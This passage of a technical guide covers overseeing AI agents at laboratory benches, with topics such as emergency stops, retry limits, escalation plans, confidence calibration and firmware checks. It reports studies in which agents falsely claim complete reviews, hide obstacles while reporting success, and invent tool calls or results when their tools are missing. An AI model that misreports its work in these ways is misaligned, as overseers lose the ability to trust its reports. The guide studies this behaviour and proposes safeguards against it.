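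If the connection drops and the agent gets no reply to "add 5 millilitres", it can't tell whether the pump received the command, and sending it again may double the dose. A command such as "set the temperature to 39" is safe to send twice because the result is the same. Commands that add, move or use up something should carry a unique number so that the device can detect a duplicate. After reconnecting, the agent should read how much the pump has delivered before it sends another command. The droplet platform in Möller and colleagues' study had no such numbers on its messages, so the system ran one experiment at a time and checked that each reply matched the liquid it had requested.

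### Stop categories and safe states

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately, and the moving parts coast or brake to a halt.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and then removes the power. On the modular robots in RobCo's *Safety Specifications (preliminary)*, the power goes off after 300 milliseconds.
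- Category 2 slows the machine under control and leaves the power on, so that an arm can hold its position.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 1 is the usual choice for robots that work beside people, according to the notes in *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety*, and category 0 is for cases where the controller cannot be trusted to slow the machine.

These categories cover machinery, but a chemical reaction carries on when the motors stop. Suppose the overnight flask contains 0.5 moles of reagent that hasn't reacted yet, and each mole will release 150 kilojoules. If someone cuts power to the whole bench, the chiller stops too. With one kilogram of mixture and a heat capacity of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the temperature could rise by

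0.5 × 150 / (1 × 2) = 37.5 °C

From 60 °C, that would take the mixture well past 77 °C, the boiling point of ethyl acetate, a common solvent. The safe state here is with the pump off and the chiller and stirrer on. The chemist can also limit the feed so that the flask never holds more than 0.1 moles of unreacted reagent. The temperature can then rise by at most 7.5 °C, so the mixture stays below boiling even if all the power fails.

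Cutting the power can do other kinds of harm. An ion trap loses its ions when its radio-frequency field turns off. A board that loses power while the agent is flashing it may not start again, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop its plate. Whoever sets up the bench should write down the safe state of each device and wire the stop button to put the devices in those states, so that anyone can use it without specialist knowledge.

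Anyone in the room, the remote supervisor, the fixed software and the agent should all be able to stop a run without asking. Restarting should be harder, and the agent shouldn't be able to clear a stop that somebody else ordered. Under IEC 60204-1, releasing an emergency stop only permits a restart and must not cause one. A stop also has to halt all the machines that are working together. In Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots*, an agent coordinated four robot applications that handed payloads to one another. If only one arm in such a group stops, the next may reach for a payload that isn't there. Nobody pressed the emergency stop during the Toronto campaign, so a laboratory should test its own before a run, with water in the flask.

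### When to try again

Many faults don't call for a stop. At Genentech, Claude chose pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of the protein bovine serum albumin, trying to match an expert's transfers on the same plate. noze reports that it settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, which the company's specialists considered reasonable. During this work, Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip and when it failed to detect liquid.

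This approach failed with bubbles, which form easily in viscous solutions, change the volume drawn up, interfere with the level sensors and distort the final optical reading. Claude's retries in the same well only produced more foam until a person stepped in, as Buntz (2026) also recounts in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*. A missed tip leaves the sample unchanged, so a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, but each attempt in the foaming well made the next less likely to work.

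A workable rule is that an agent may repeat an action unchanged only if the failed attempt altered nothing physical and the cause could clear on its own, as when a plate reader is busy. If the attempt may have altered the sample or the equipment, the agent must first change or restore the physical condition, for example by using a clean well or waiting for foam to settle, and confirm this with a measurement. Changing a software setting doesn't count as changing the physical condition. If the agent can't make the change, or the same fault returns afterwards, it calls a person. *BioAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for long laboratory protocols, likewise uses the current state of the experiment to decide whether a retry is allowed or something must be restored first.

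The limit on retries can be low. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary and recur only 5% of the time, while 20% persist until somebody fixes them. After one failed retry, the chance that the fault is persistent is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%

A second retry would then succeed only about 16% of the time, and a third, if that failed too, about 1%. AILA allowed up to 20 rounds of corrections to faulty code. That limit is fine for code that fails before anything moves, but risky for a script that crashes after lowering the tip. The retry count should also carry over between sessions on the same sample, so that the agent can't reset it by starting a new one.

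Retries can distort an experiment's results even when they work. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that a weak signal may come from a failed action, an ambiguous measurement or a valid negative result. An agent that retries until it sees a signal will discard valid negative results. The paper argues that only an independent physical reference can separate these cases. For a suspected failure to dispense, that could be the weight of the plate. The paper also treats a remade sample as a new object that has its own history and needs a new entry in the records.

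Repeating an analysis is safer, because the data stay the same. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026), a standard procedure failed on 20 of 203 spectra from thin films. The agent, which could adjust only certain fitting parameters within bounds, recovered 16 of them and returned no result for the other four. An agent that had to return a result might keep adjusting the fit until it produced one.

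Something other than the agent should also check any recovery. Automata (2026), which sells laboratory automation, says that when its platform detects labware in the wrong slot, it prompts Claude for a diagnosis and a recovery, then assesses the proposal itself. QuEra's laser script did not falsely report success in any of its five failed trials, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*.

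### Actions with uncertain outcomes

Genentech's researchers knew what would happen to the foam, but in other work even an expert can't predict what an action will do. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Boston College in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*. A scanning tunnelling microscope can image individual atoms by moving a sharp metal tip just above a surface and measuring a tiny current. The image quality depends on the last few atoms of the tip, which the operator can't observe directly. To improve a poor tip, the operator applies a voltage pulse or presses the tip briefly into the sample, which may sharpen it or make it worse. In one run, two identical pulses of 5 volts for 1 millisecond had opposite effects.

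The team's control software, Quailbot, gives the agent a fixed list of settings and actions. After each change, the software takes the measurements that a person has linked to that action and returns them before the agent chooses its next step, so the agent can't skip them.

An operator trained the agent as an apprentice. At first the agent had to ask permission before acting, while the operator watched the instrument's screen and the agent's transcript and corrected mistakes. The operator taught it both techniques and judgement, such as how to distinguish dirt on the surface from a fault in the tip. The agent saved notes on what it learned for later runs. It still needed two messages from the operator in its final training run. In one correction, the operator pointed out that the agent was raising the shaking amplitude in gradual steps, which made each shake of the tip far longer than it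 had planned.

The team then deliberately spoiled a tip and gave the agent only a starting prompt. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent produced a usable tip in 71 minutes. During that run, it withdrew the tip when a partial scan showed something rising towards it. Using Claude Opus 5 and a different tip, the agent succeeded in 116 minutes, although the motor that moves the tip across the sample had jammed. The jam was described in the prompt, and the agent made shorter moves and checked each one. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, failed with the same prompt and jam.

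A human expert judged the raw images afterwards, helped by a score for how clearly the atomic lattice stands out from the background. The score rose from 20.7 to 295.4 in the first run and reached 79.5 in the second. Two unaided successes on one microscope show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of its success rate.

*When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors in language-model agents, distinguishes between recognising an error and recovering from it. The Boston agents often recognised that something was wrong without finding the cause.

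- The team fitted a bent tip without telling the agent. The agent claimed to see the atomic lattice, and the operator rejected the claim. It later blamed odd current spikes on a second point at the end of the tip, and stopped when it had tried everything it knew. The operator then took over and couldn't get a full image either, so the available measurements may not have been enough to identify the bend.
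- With a straight tip, the agent worked for 222 minutes, found no clean surface and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. The operator instead turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, a mechanical adjustment that software couldn't make. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild shake, so the tip may have been nearly ready all along.
- When the motor first jammed, nobody told the agent. It guessed that the tip had walked off the crystal onto glue, and ordered longer moves. The operator explained the jam and raised the motor voltage, which the agent had no permission to do. Even then, 6,000 commanded steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres. The agent did eventually deliver a good tip.

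In these cases the agent lacked information or a physical ability, and more retries wouldn't have supplied either. A progress alarm would help by calling somebody when the image hasn't improved for an hour, even if every device is working normally. In the 222-minute run, it might have brought the operator to the sample holder a couple of hours earlier. The agent should also have a list of what it can't see or do, so that it can name the likely causes when it asks for help.

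### An escalation plan for one night

Outside working hours, the safe state has to last until someone arrives. Before QuEra automated its laser recovery, specialists sometimes had to drive in at 2 a.m. For the overnight reaction, suppose the system calls the on-call chemist, then a second person if there is no answer within ten minutes. If the second person also has ten minutes to answer and both live 40 minutes away, the flask may have to wait an hour, so two hours of battery power for the chiller and stirrer would be sensible. An outside service should make the calls, and it should also raise an alarm when it loses contact with the bench, since a power failure could stop the bench from sending one.

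| Event | Automatic response | Who gets a call | What may resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent silent for 15 minutes | Pump stops; cooling and stirring continue; software restarts the agent once | On-call chemist, if the restart fails | Feed, after the agent has read the flask's present state |
| Pump loses its connection for 30 seconds | Pump stops itself | On-call chemist, after 10 minutes | Feed, after software has read the volume delivered |
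| Robot fails to pick up a tip | One retry | Nobody | Sampling, if the retry works |
| Bubbles in a sample | No repeat in that vial; one fresh sample after a short rest | Nobody | Sampling, if the fresh sample is clear |
| Two half-hourly samples missing in a row | Pump stops, since the amount of unreacted reagent is unknown | On-call chemist | Feed, after a good sample and approval by phone |
| Flask 3 °C too warm | Pump stops; chiller goes to maximum | On-call chemist, at once | Feed, after approval by phone |
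| Stirrer stops | Pump stops; cooling continues; stirrer stays off | On-call chemist, at once | Nothing, until the chemist has inspected the flask |
| Agent makes three requests outside the campaign | Software blocks them, suspends the agent and stops the pump | Project lead, in the morning | Agent, after a person has read the log |
| Mains power fails | Feed valve springs shut; batteries run the chiller and stirrer | On-call chemist and building staff | Nothing when power returns, until the chemist restarts it |
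| Someone presses the emergency stop | Robot makes a category 1 stop; pump stops; cooling and stirring continue | On-call chemist and building staff | Nothing, until the chemist resets it in person |

The stirrer has the strictest rule of any single device because restarting it looks harmless. While it is off, unmixed reagent can collect in a layer, and switching it back on brings all of it into the reaction at once.

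## Judging the agent's reports and stated confidence

After the overnight reaction finishes without an alarm, the agent might report that it took all 24 samples, that 94% of the starting material has reacted, and that it is 98% confident in this figure. The chemist can check the number of samples against the log and measure the conversion again. She can't check the 98% in the same way, because a single right or wrong result is consistent with almost any probability.

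No laboratory can repeat every measurement, so a reliable confidence figure from the agent would save a lot of work. On present evidence, an agent's stated confidence can help a laboratory choose which claims to check first, but it is too inaccurate to justify leaving any unchecked. A laboratory can make exceptions for minor, repetitive claims once it has compared the agent's stated confidence with the agent's results on the same bench.

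### Calibration and ranking

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the claims it makes with 90% confidence, about 90% should be true. (This has nothing to do with calibrating an instrument.) The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Someone sorts the claims into groups by stated confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average stated confidence|

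where n is the number of claims in a group, N is the total, and the sum runs over all groups. A perfectly calibrated agent scores 0.

Confidence can also be useful for ranking, if it tends to be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. The measure for this is ROC-AUC:

ROC-AUC = P(a right claim has higher confidence than a wrong one) + ½ P(they tie)

with both claims drawn at random. A score of 1 means that every right claim outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

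The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an agent makes 100 claims and 75 are right. It states 99% confidence in 50 of them, and 45 of those are right. It states 90% confidence in the other 50, and only 30 of those are right.

| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | ROC-AUC |
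|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 90%, as the agent stated | 0.195 | 0.214 | 0.70 |
| 90% and 60%, the true rates | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 |
| 75% for every claim | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |

The agent's confidence figures are badly wrong as probabilities, but they rank its claims exactly as well as the true rates of correctness do. If 75% of the claims are correct, an agent that states 75% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help anyone choose which claims to check. Someone who sees only a measure of calibration or only a measure of ranking can therefore easily misjudge an agent.

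Real agents show the same split. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 shop in a simulated online store and state its confidence at each step. Its final confidence had a good ROC-AUC (0.861) but a very poor ECE (0.484). It completed about 32% of the tasks.

### How accurate the confidence has to be

Under the same cost rule as for the $400 plate, a check that catches every error is worth making whenever

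chance of error > cost of check / loss

Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and an undetected error wastes 10 hours. The check is worth making if the chance of error is above a threshold of 20 / 600, or about 3.3%. If an agent states 98% confidence, the implied chance of error is 2% and the expected loss is 12 minutes, so the check appears unnecessary. But if the agent is right only 90% of the time, the expected loss is 60 minutes, and each skipped check wastes a net 40 minutes on average.

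In this example, an overstatement of eight percentage points reverses the decision. Agents' measured errors are often several times larger.

The threshold also determines how much evidence a laboratory needs before it can stop checking. It would need about 90 consecutive claims without an error to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that the error rate is below 3.3%, which is feasible for routine pipetting. If an error would waste 1,000 hours, perhaps by ruining a cell line that took half a year to grow, the threshold falls to 0.033% and the laboratory would need about 9,000 clean results, so it should check every such claim, whatever the agent's confidence.

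### What tests of agents have found

Researchers have measured agents' confidence mainly on general-knowledge questions, websites, code and simulated households. Hardly any of this work used physical equipment, and none of the most relevant 2026 studies did. The exact figures won't apply to work at a bench, but agents may make the same kinds of error there.

The most consistent finding is that agents are overconfident. Matsnev compared three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence. The first asks for a figure and an explanation at every step. The second also keeps the earlier figures in the agent's history for it to consider. The third adds a separate estimate of whether the user's request is missing something. Matsnev tested each method with five models on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, and all three methods overstated success. For GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error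 (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

The confidence still helped to rank successful runs above failed ones, but how much it helped depended on the task. Across methods, the ROC-AUC of GPT-5.1's final-step confidence was 0.81–0.90 in the online store and 0.85–0.95 in simulated household tasks. On copies of real websites it was 0.42–0.73, so one of the methods did worse there than chance (0.5).

The third method addresses a problem that also occurs in laboratories, where an agent may be confident in its next action while working from an incomplete request. AutoLabs, for example, left out a cooling step that nobody had mentioned. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks and counted how often the agents asked for clarification. The separate estimate generally made them better at this, but GPT-5.1 still asked in only about 48% of the incomplete household tasks and 11% of the incomplete shopping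 tasks. It is therefore sensible to ask a bench agent both "Is anything missing from this request?" and "Did this step work?", but a "no" to the first is weak evidence that the request is complete.

Asking the agent for more self-assessment may also lower its task success. The average fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate, a small difference. Matsnev suggests that the extra questions use up reasoning the agent needs for the task, which is plausible but not established.

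### Tools that cannot say no

Giving an agent tools can make its confidence less reliable. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, without tools, with tools, and with tools after training in how to use them. The study recorded how confident the model was in its answers to questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Task | No tools | Tools | Tools and training |
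|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, with a search tool | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Competition mathematics, with code execution | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |

Search made the model more accurate overall, raising its score on the general-knowledge questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, but it also made the model more confident in the answers it still got wrong. Code execution lowered confidence in wrong answers to 0.868, which is still far too high.

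Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the model seems to treat having searched as evidence that it has found the answer. The study can't fully separate the effect of the tool from that of the subject, because search was used for general knowledge and code for mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model may also behave differently from a large one.

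If the explanation is right, many laboratory instruments are like search tools, because they give the agent a result whether or not the step worked. A plate reader returns a number for an empty well, and a driver's "OK" may mean only that the command arrived. An instrument becomes more like a code interpreter if its failures are visible. For example, every plate could include a blank and a known standard, and software could return an error when either reading is out of range.

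### Confidence late in a run

Averages over a whole run can hide the point at which an agent's confidence goes wrong. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reviewed 120 papers and sorted them by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it, and the stage of the agent's work where it arises. They then tested how four models' forecasts of final success changed during a run.

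Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions that required combining facts from several articles. At the first step it understated its chance of success by about 17 percentage points, and by the sixth it overstated it by 32 points. These errors partly cancel in its overall expected calibration error (ECE), which looks tolerable at 0.125. Google's larger Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, 72% against 66%, but its ECE was about twice as high, at 0.248. A laboratory can't assume that a more capable model will judge its own work better.

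Two smaller models carried out simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Over the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overstated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8B by 83. Llama's forecasts had a ROC-AUC of 0.293, below the 0.5 expected from chance, so a supervisor would have done better to reverse them. All four models were overconfident towards the end of a run, when a bench agent typically writes its report.

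Counting steps predicted success much better in the household tasks, with a ROC-AUC of 0.755 for the Qwen runs and 0.768 for the Llama runs. An agent that has been working for a long time is probably stuck. Matsnev found a related effect when he multiplied GPT-5.1's confidence scores across all the steps of a household task. Replacing the scores with random numbers still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.92–0.94, because the product mostly reflected the length of the run. On a bench, a confidence signal should predict success better than elapsed time does before anyone relies on it.

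An agent that accurately estimates each step's chance of success can still misjudge the chance that the whole run succeeds. Suppose each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time. Both succeed in 81% of runs if their failures are unrelated, 90% if they always fail together, and 80% if they never do. An agent could be perfectly calibrated on each step without knowing which of these applies. In the Qwen household runs, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would get that far without an error, but 62% did.

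Lin and colleagues also found that the first mistake came, on average, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth for Llama. At that step, both models reported about 85% confidence in the action. The agent later returned to its pre-error state in roughly six out of ten cases. But it went on to complete the task less than 10% of the time with one model and exactly 10% with the other, because recovery had used up too many of its 50 steps. Reagents and time are also limited at a bench, which is a reason to check early steps even if the agent reports high confidence in them.

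### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Developers can train an agent to state more accurate confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each household task six times and rewarded it at every step according to

1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, the model earns the highest reward by stating its true chance of success.

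The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the trained models stating lower confidence overall, with their average falling from 48% to 8–16%. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, so a model could reach an ECE near zero by always stating 5.7%.

Early warning also improved. For the first three steps, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.69 to 0.74–0.79. Among the 10% of early steps where the model was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. About 20% of all attempts succeeded.

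However, the model mainly became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. It didn't become measurably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In a second simulated environment, TextWorld, it became somewhat better at telling attempts apart in the first three steps, but this improvement disappeared over the full run.

Laboratories need agents that can tell both which kinds of task are error-prone and which individual attempts failed. An agent trained this way might learn that protein solutions are harder to pipette than water, which technicians already know, and still fail to recognise the particular transfer that went wrong. Most laboratories also rent their models and can't retrain them, so they need a way to correct the stated confidence without changing the model.

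### False reports are a separate problem

A poorly calibrated agent is too confident, or not confident enough, about things it doesn't know. An agent can also misreport what its own log records. If the log of tool calls contains 19 samples, the report "I took all 24 samples" is false. Better calibration wouldn't prevent this error, but software can catch it by comparing the report with the log.

Overclaiming is common in work with files. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code small enough for each model to take in at once. The tasks were feasible, and the instructions asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

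Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, or more than half of all runs: in 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within a family were no more honest about the gaps.

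False claims of a full review also hid defects. The team had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew to look further.

Telling the agents to delegate work to other agents made the reviews more complete. But for each of six models, at least 83% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose the gap. A laboratory that adds a second agent to a job should therefore not expect the report to disclose gaps more reliably.

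These rates come from only five demanding tasks, which the team designed to require thorough reading. None involved physical equipment. The closest equivalent at a bench is a long, tedious job, such as inspecting 96 wells or reading a night's worth of device logs, where doing all the work takes far more effort than saying it is done. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward appearing to complete the work, though they didn't test this.

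A report that leaves out an obstacle can mislead as much as one that makes a false claim. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments by Guo and colleagues (2026), who made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would conceal the problem and report success. In a laboratory, the obstacle might be an empty reagent bottle, and a report that doesn't mention it could list 20 compounds as inactive when the robot never tested them.

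### Invented results when the tools are missing

An agent may also report a result that no tool returned. *AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) tested this with an assistant for laser-based metal 3D printing. Claude Opus 4.5 could call software that predicts how much molten metal will spatter and what defects to expect at a given laser power and speed. The software's predictions came from models fitted to 279 simulations, and nobody operated a printer.

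In the main benchmark of 145 prompts and 725 runs, the agent had its tools. It passed the right inputs to the software in 98.5% of the prompts that tested this, and it reported the spatter values and defect types faithfully. When the researchers took the tools away, the same model invented tool calls or model outputs in 80% of runs, but this is not the rate at which a working agent makes up data.

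A bench agent can lose its tools by accident, for example when an instrument's server crashes or a login expires overnight. AgentAM includes two protections that a laboratory can copy. If a predictive model fails to load, the server returns an explicit error instead of a number. A filter outside the language model also checks each answer before the user sees it. In tests, the filter blocked every invented tool call and none of the 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool, although with so few answers the true rate of wrongful blocking could be as high as 10%. It was less effective against unsupported predictions that did not include an invented tool call.

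A stricter rule suits measurements, with software rejecting any measured value in a report unless it matches a result that an instrument returned. This would stop invented readings, but it wouldn't catch an agent misinterpreting a real one. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose grasping software reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The paper separates four questions: whether the device accepted the request, whether the action ended, whether the physical effect is there, and whether it satisfies what the user wanted. A log of tool calls is usually enough to answer only the first two. An unsupported claim about a radio link, or an agent's claim that an optimisation has converged, also needs a new measurement.

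The simplest way to reduce false reports is to have the agent write less of the report. Fixed software can use the device records to fill in the number of samples, the retries, the refused commands and the wells with no reading. The agent then writes the interpretation, and if it omits any of these facts, they still appear in the report.

### Measuring calibration on one's own bench

Published figures come from other tasks, so a laboratory has to measure its own agent. This takes a few weeks of ordinary work and care in choosing what to check.

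1. Choose one kind of claim with a definite answer, such as "this transfer was within 5% of the target volume". Calibration for pipetting says little about calibration for interpreting spectra, so each kind of claim needs its own record.

2. Have the agent state a probability every time, in the same words, and store it before anyone knows the outcome. "Fairly sure" is no use because nobody can score it.

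3. Check every claim with an independent measurement, or a random selection if there are too many. The selection must not depend on the agent's confidence. If people check only the doubtful claims, they will never find out how often the confident ones are wrong.

4. Sort the claims into three or four groups by confidence and compare the stated and observed rates. The direction of the error matters as much as its size, so record whether the agent was too high or too low, separately for the start and end of runs.

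5. Calculate the ROC-AUC, and compare it with that of something simple that was available at the time, such as the number of steps so far or the type of liquid.

6. Base decisions on the cautious end of the estimate. Suppose the agent stated at least 95% for 60 transfers and four of them were wrong. The observed error rate is 6.7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. With a threshold of 3.3%, the checks should continue.

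The uncertainty is even wider if the 60 transfers came from only a few runs, because one clogged tip could have caused all four errors. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend treating the whole run as the unit when estimating uncertainty.

The simplest way to use the results is to make a table that converts stated confidence into observed accuracy. If claims stated at 95% or more turn out to be right 93% of the time, the laboratory reads them as 93%. This corrects the probabilities but can't improve the ranking of claims from least to most likely to be right. When Lin and colleagues applied such a correction to Llama's household forecasts, the ECE fell below 0.001, but the ROC-AUC was 0.498, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. The correction had changed every forecast to about 11%.

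A more elaborate version also takes account of the task. XConf, the system described in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), stores each of an agent's past tasks with the agent's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the agent stated about the same confidence, and calculates how often the agent was right. The agent then sees these cases and restates its confidence, and XConf averages this new figure with the calculated success rate.

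A common alternative is to run the same task ten times and see how often the answers agree. XConf matched or beat this method at ranking in 23 of 24 comparisons and needed only one attempt. That is a considerable advantage at a bench, where ten attempts could use up ten samples. The tests covered nine benchmarks of reasoning, code, images and simulated or software tasks. A laboratory with only 40 checked results would have to use the simple table instead.

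The measurement needs repeating whenever a change could affect the agent's errors or how it reports them, such as a new model version, a reworded prompt, a different instrument or driver, an unfamiliar sample type, or much longer runs. Zhang and colleagues found that one model's track record usually worked only slightly less well for another model, but failed where the two made different mistakes. A vendor's update is therefore enough reason to repeat the measurement, even if the new model is better at the task.

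Between these occasions, a small random check will reveal drift. If a claim type normally has a 5% error rate, five or more errors in 30 random checks would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. After such a result, the laboratory should go back to checking everything until it knows the cause.

### Ordering the queue

Most laboratories have more claims than they have time to check, so they need to decide which to check first. An agent's confidence can set that order without being calibrated, since only the ranking matters. Zhang and colleagues found that setting aside the 10% of agent tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. This best case is close to the largest gain possible. If 80% of tasks succeed and every task set aside is a failure, the success rate rises to 88.9%, a gain of 8.9 points.

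The agent that states either 99% or 90% confidence is a more ordinary case. It made 25 errors in 100 claims. A person with time for 20 checks would find five errors on average by choosing claims at random, and eight by choosing from the 90% group. If errors were instead more common among the more confident claims, as they were for Llama, checking the less confident group would find only two.

That risk is the main argument for ignoring confidence altogether. Ranking the claims by a step counter or the type of task may work better, takes no extra effort, and isn't affected when the vendor updates the model. People may also check a result less carefully if it is marked 99%. And an agent that falsely reports a complete job will probably not give that claim a low probability, so the claims that most need checking may be checked last.

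These objections are decisive for a new agent with no record on the bench. They are weaker once the laboratory has tested the confidence ranking and found that it beats the simple alternatives, because reviewers who ignore it will then find fewer errors in the same time. Reviewers can also judge the evidence before they see the agent's stated confidence.

A reasonable compromise is to order only the optional checks by confidence and to keep some of them random. With 15 checks on the less confident claims and five drawn at random from the rest, the person in the example would find about seven errors, one fewer than with strict ordering. In return, the random checks show whether the confident claims are still reliable enough to be checked last. Mandatory checks, such as those on irreversible steps and on results that other people will rely on, are done regardless of the agent's confidence.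 So is the comparison of the report with the log, which software can run on every report at almost no cost.

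## Verifying firmware, boards and radio links

A log of tool calls can show that an agent flashed a board and got a reading back, but not that the board works. To establish that, embedded engineers run a series of checks, each closer to the finished product than the last. The early checks take seconds and the late ones can take weeks, so it makes sense to run them in order and stop at the first failure.

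| Check | Finds, for example | Misses, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Code that is invalid in its language | A valid command to the wrong pin |
| Static analysis | Data written past the end of its memory | Sound code based on a misread data sheet |
| Simulation | The wrong response to a simulated button | Anything the hardware model leaves out |
| Flashing, then reading the image back | An old image still on the board | Whether the new image is any good |
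| Electrical measurement | A short circuit, or a pulse of the wrong length | Whether the pulse means the right thing |
| Function | A light that stays off when someone presses the button | Conditions nobody tried |
| Test with the receiving device | Packets that the real receiver rejects | Other receivers, distances and interference |
| Long run | A slow memory leak | Faults that rarely occur within the test's length |

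### From source code to a running image

A successful build is weak evidence that firmware works. In *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 write firmware for 42 tasks on each of three boards, and a person tested the results on the real hardware. Without expert notes, 11 of the 126 first attempts failed to compile or flash, and another 28 ran but did the wrong thing. Compiling and flashing therefore revealed fewer than a third of the failures. Short notes by human experts on each board and component raised the number of correct programs from 87 to 120, while notes by a language model lowered it slightly, to 84.

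Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find faults that a test might never trigger. *Finding 709 Defects in 258 Projects* (2023) reports defects found by applying one such tool, CodeQL, to open-source embedded software. In *Securing LLM-Generated Embedded Firmware through AI Agent-Driven Validation and Patching*, Abtahi and Azim (2025) combined static analysis with random inputs and timing checks on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor. They looked for memory overruns, tasks that interfere with each other, and inputs that overload the device. They report fixing 92.4% of the vulnerabilities they identified, a figure that excludes any their tools missed. They used no physical hardware, so someone would still have to measure the timing on a board.

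People usually make sure, without thinking about it, that the firmware they built is the firmware running on the board. *Giving Claude Code a Logic Analyser* (Molloy, 2026) lists four things that must be true before a firmware change has worked: the edit reached the right file, the build used that file, the board is running the image from that build, and the change has its intended effect on the board. An agent can report success when only the first has been established. Molloy, a professor at Dublin City University, connected a measuring instrument to the board's pins and set up Claude Code so that it could not finish while a build remained unmeasured. The expected values were written to a file before any measurements were taken.

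In one evening, the measurements showed that the agent's changes had not had the expected effect in two builds. They also showed a voltage reading that looked realistic but had hit the top of the instrument's range, and a 10-microsecond delay in the response to a button. This is one engineer's experience rather than a trial, but the set-up is a folder of text files that anyone can copy.

If an agent designed the board as well, checking has to start before anyone manufactures it. A new manufacturing run costs tens of thousands of dollars and adds weeks to months of delay, according to *DRCY* (Dumont, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). Standard rule checks can confirm that a reset pin is connected, but not that it leads to the circuit the data sheet requires. Simulation doesn't fill this gap, because SPICE, the usual circuit simulator, takes the list of connections as correct (*PCBSchemaGen*, 2026),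 and boards that combine microcontrollers, sensors and power supplies often have no simulation model (*pcbGPT*, 2026).

DRCY uses language models to compare every pin with the data sheet several times and reconcile the answers. Its vendor, AllSpice, wrote the paper and gives no accuracy figures, so for now it is best treated as a first pass before human review. Some checks take only about a minute, such as comparing a module's voltage with the board's before connecting them. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a 5-volt clock module made a 3.3-volt board unstable, which no firmware could have fixed.

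### Measuring the board

*JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the University of Georgia that designed, built and tested a small circuit board to filter the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity out of a sensor signal. Before building the board, the agent turned the requirement into a program with four pass-or-fail checks. If the measurements didn't cover a frequency that a check needed, the program returned "cannot evaluate", and the board could not pass.

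The agent also rehearsed the job in a simulated copy of the bench, which exposed five defects before the agent used any material. One was in the test plan, which would have rejected a correct board. The real run took 2 hours 39 minutes, and a person stood by the robot arm's emergency stop throughout but did not touch the bench. The board cut the hum by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its original amplitude. The requirement was a cut of 40 decibels, to 1/100.

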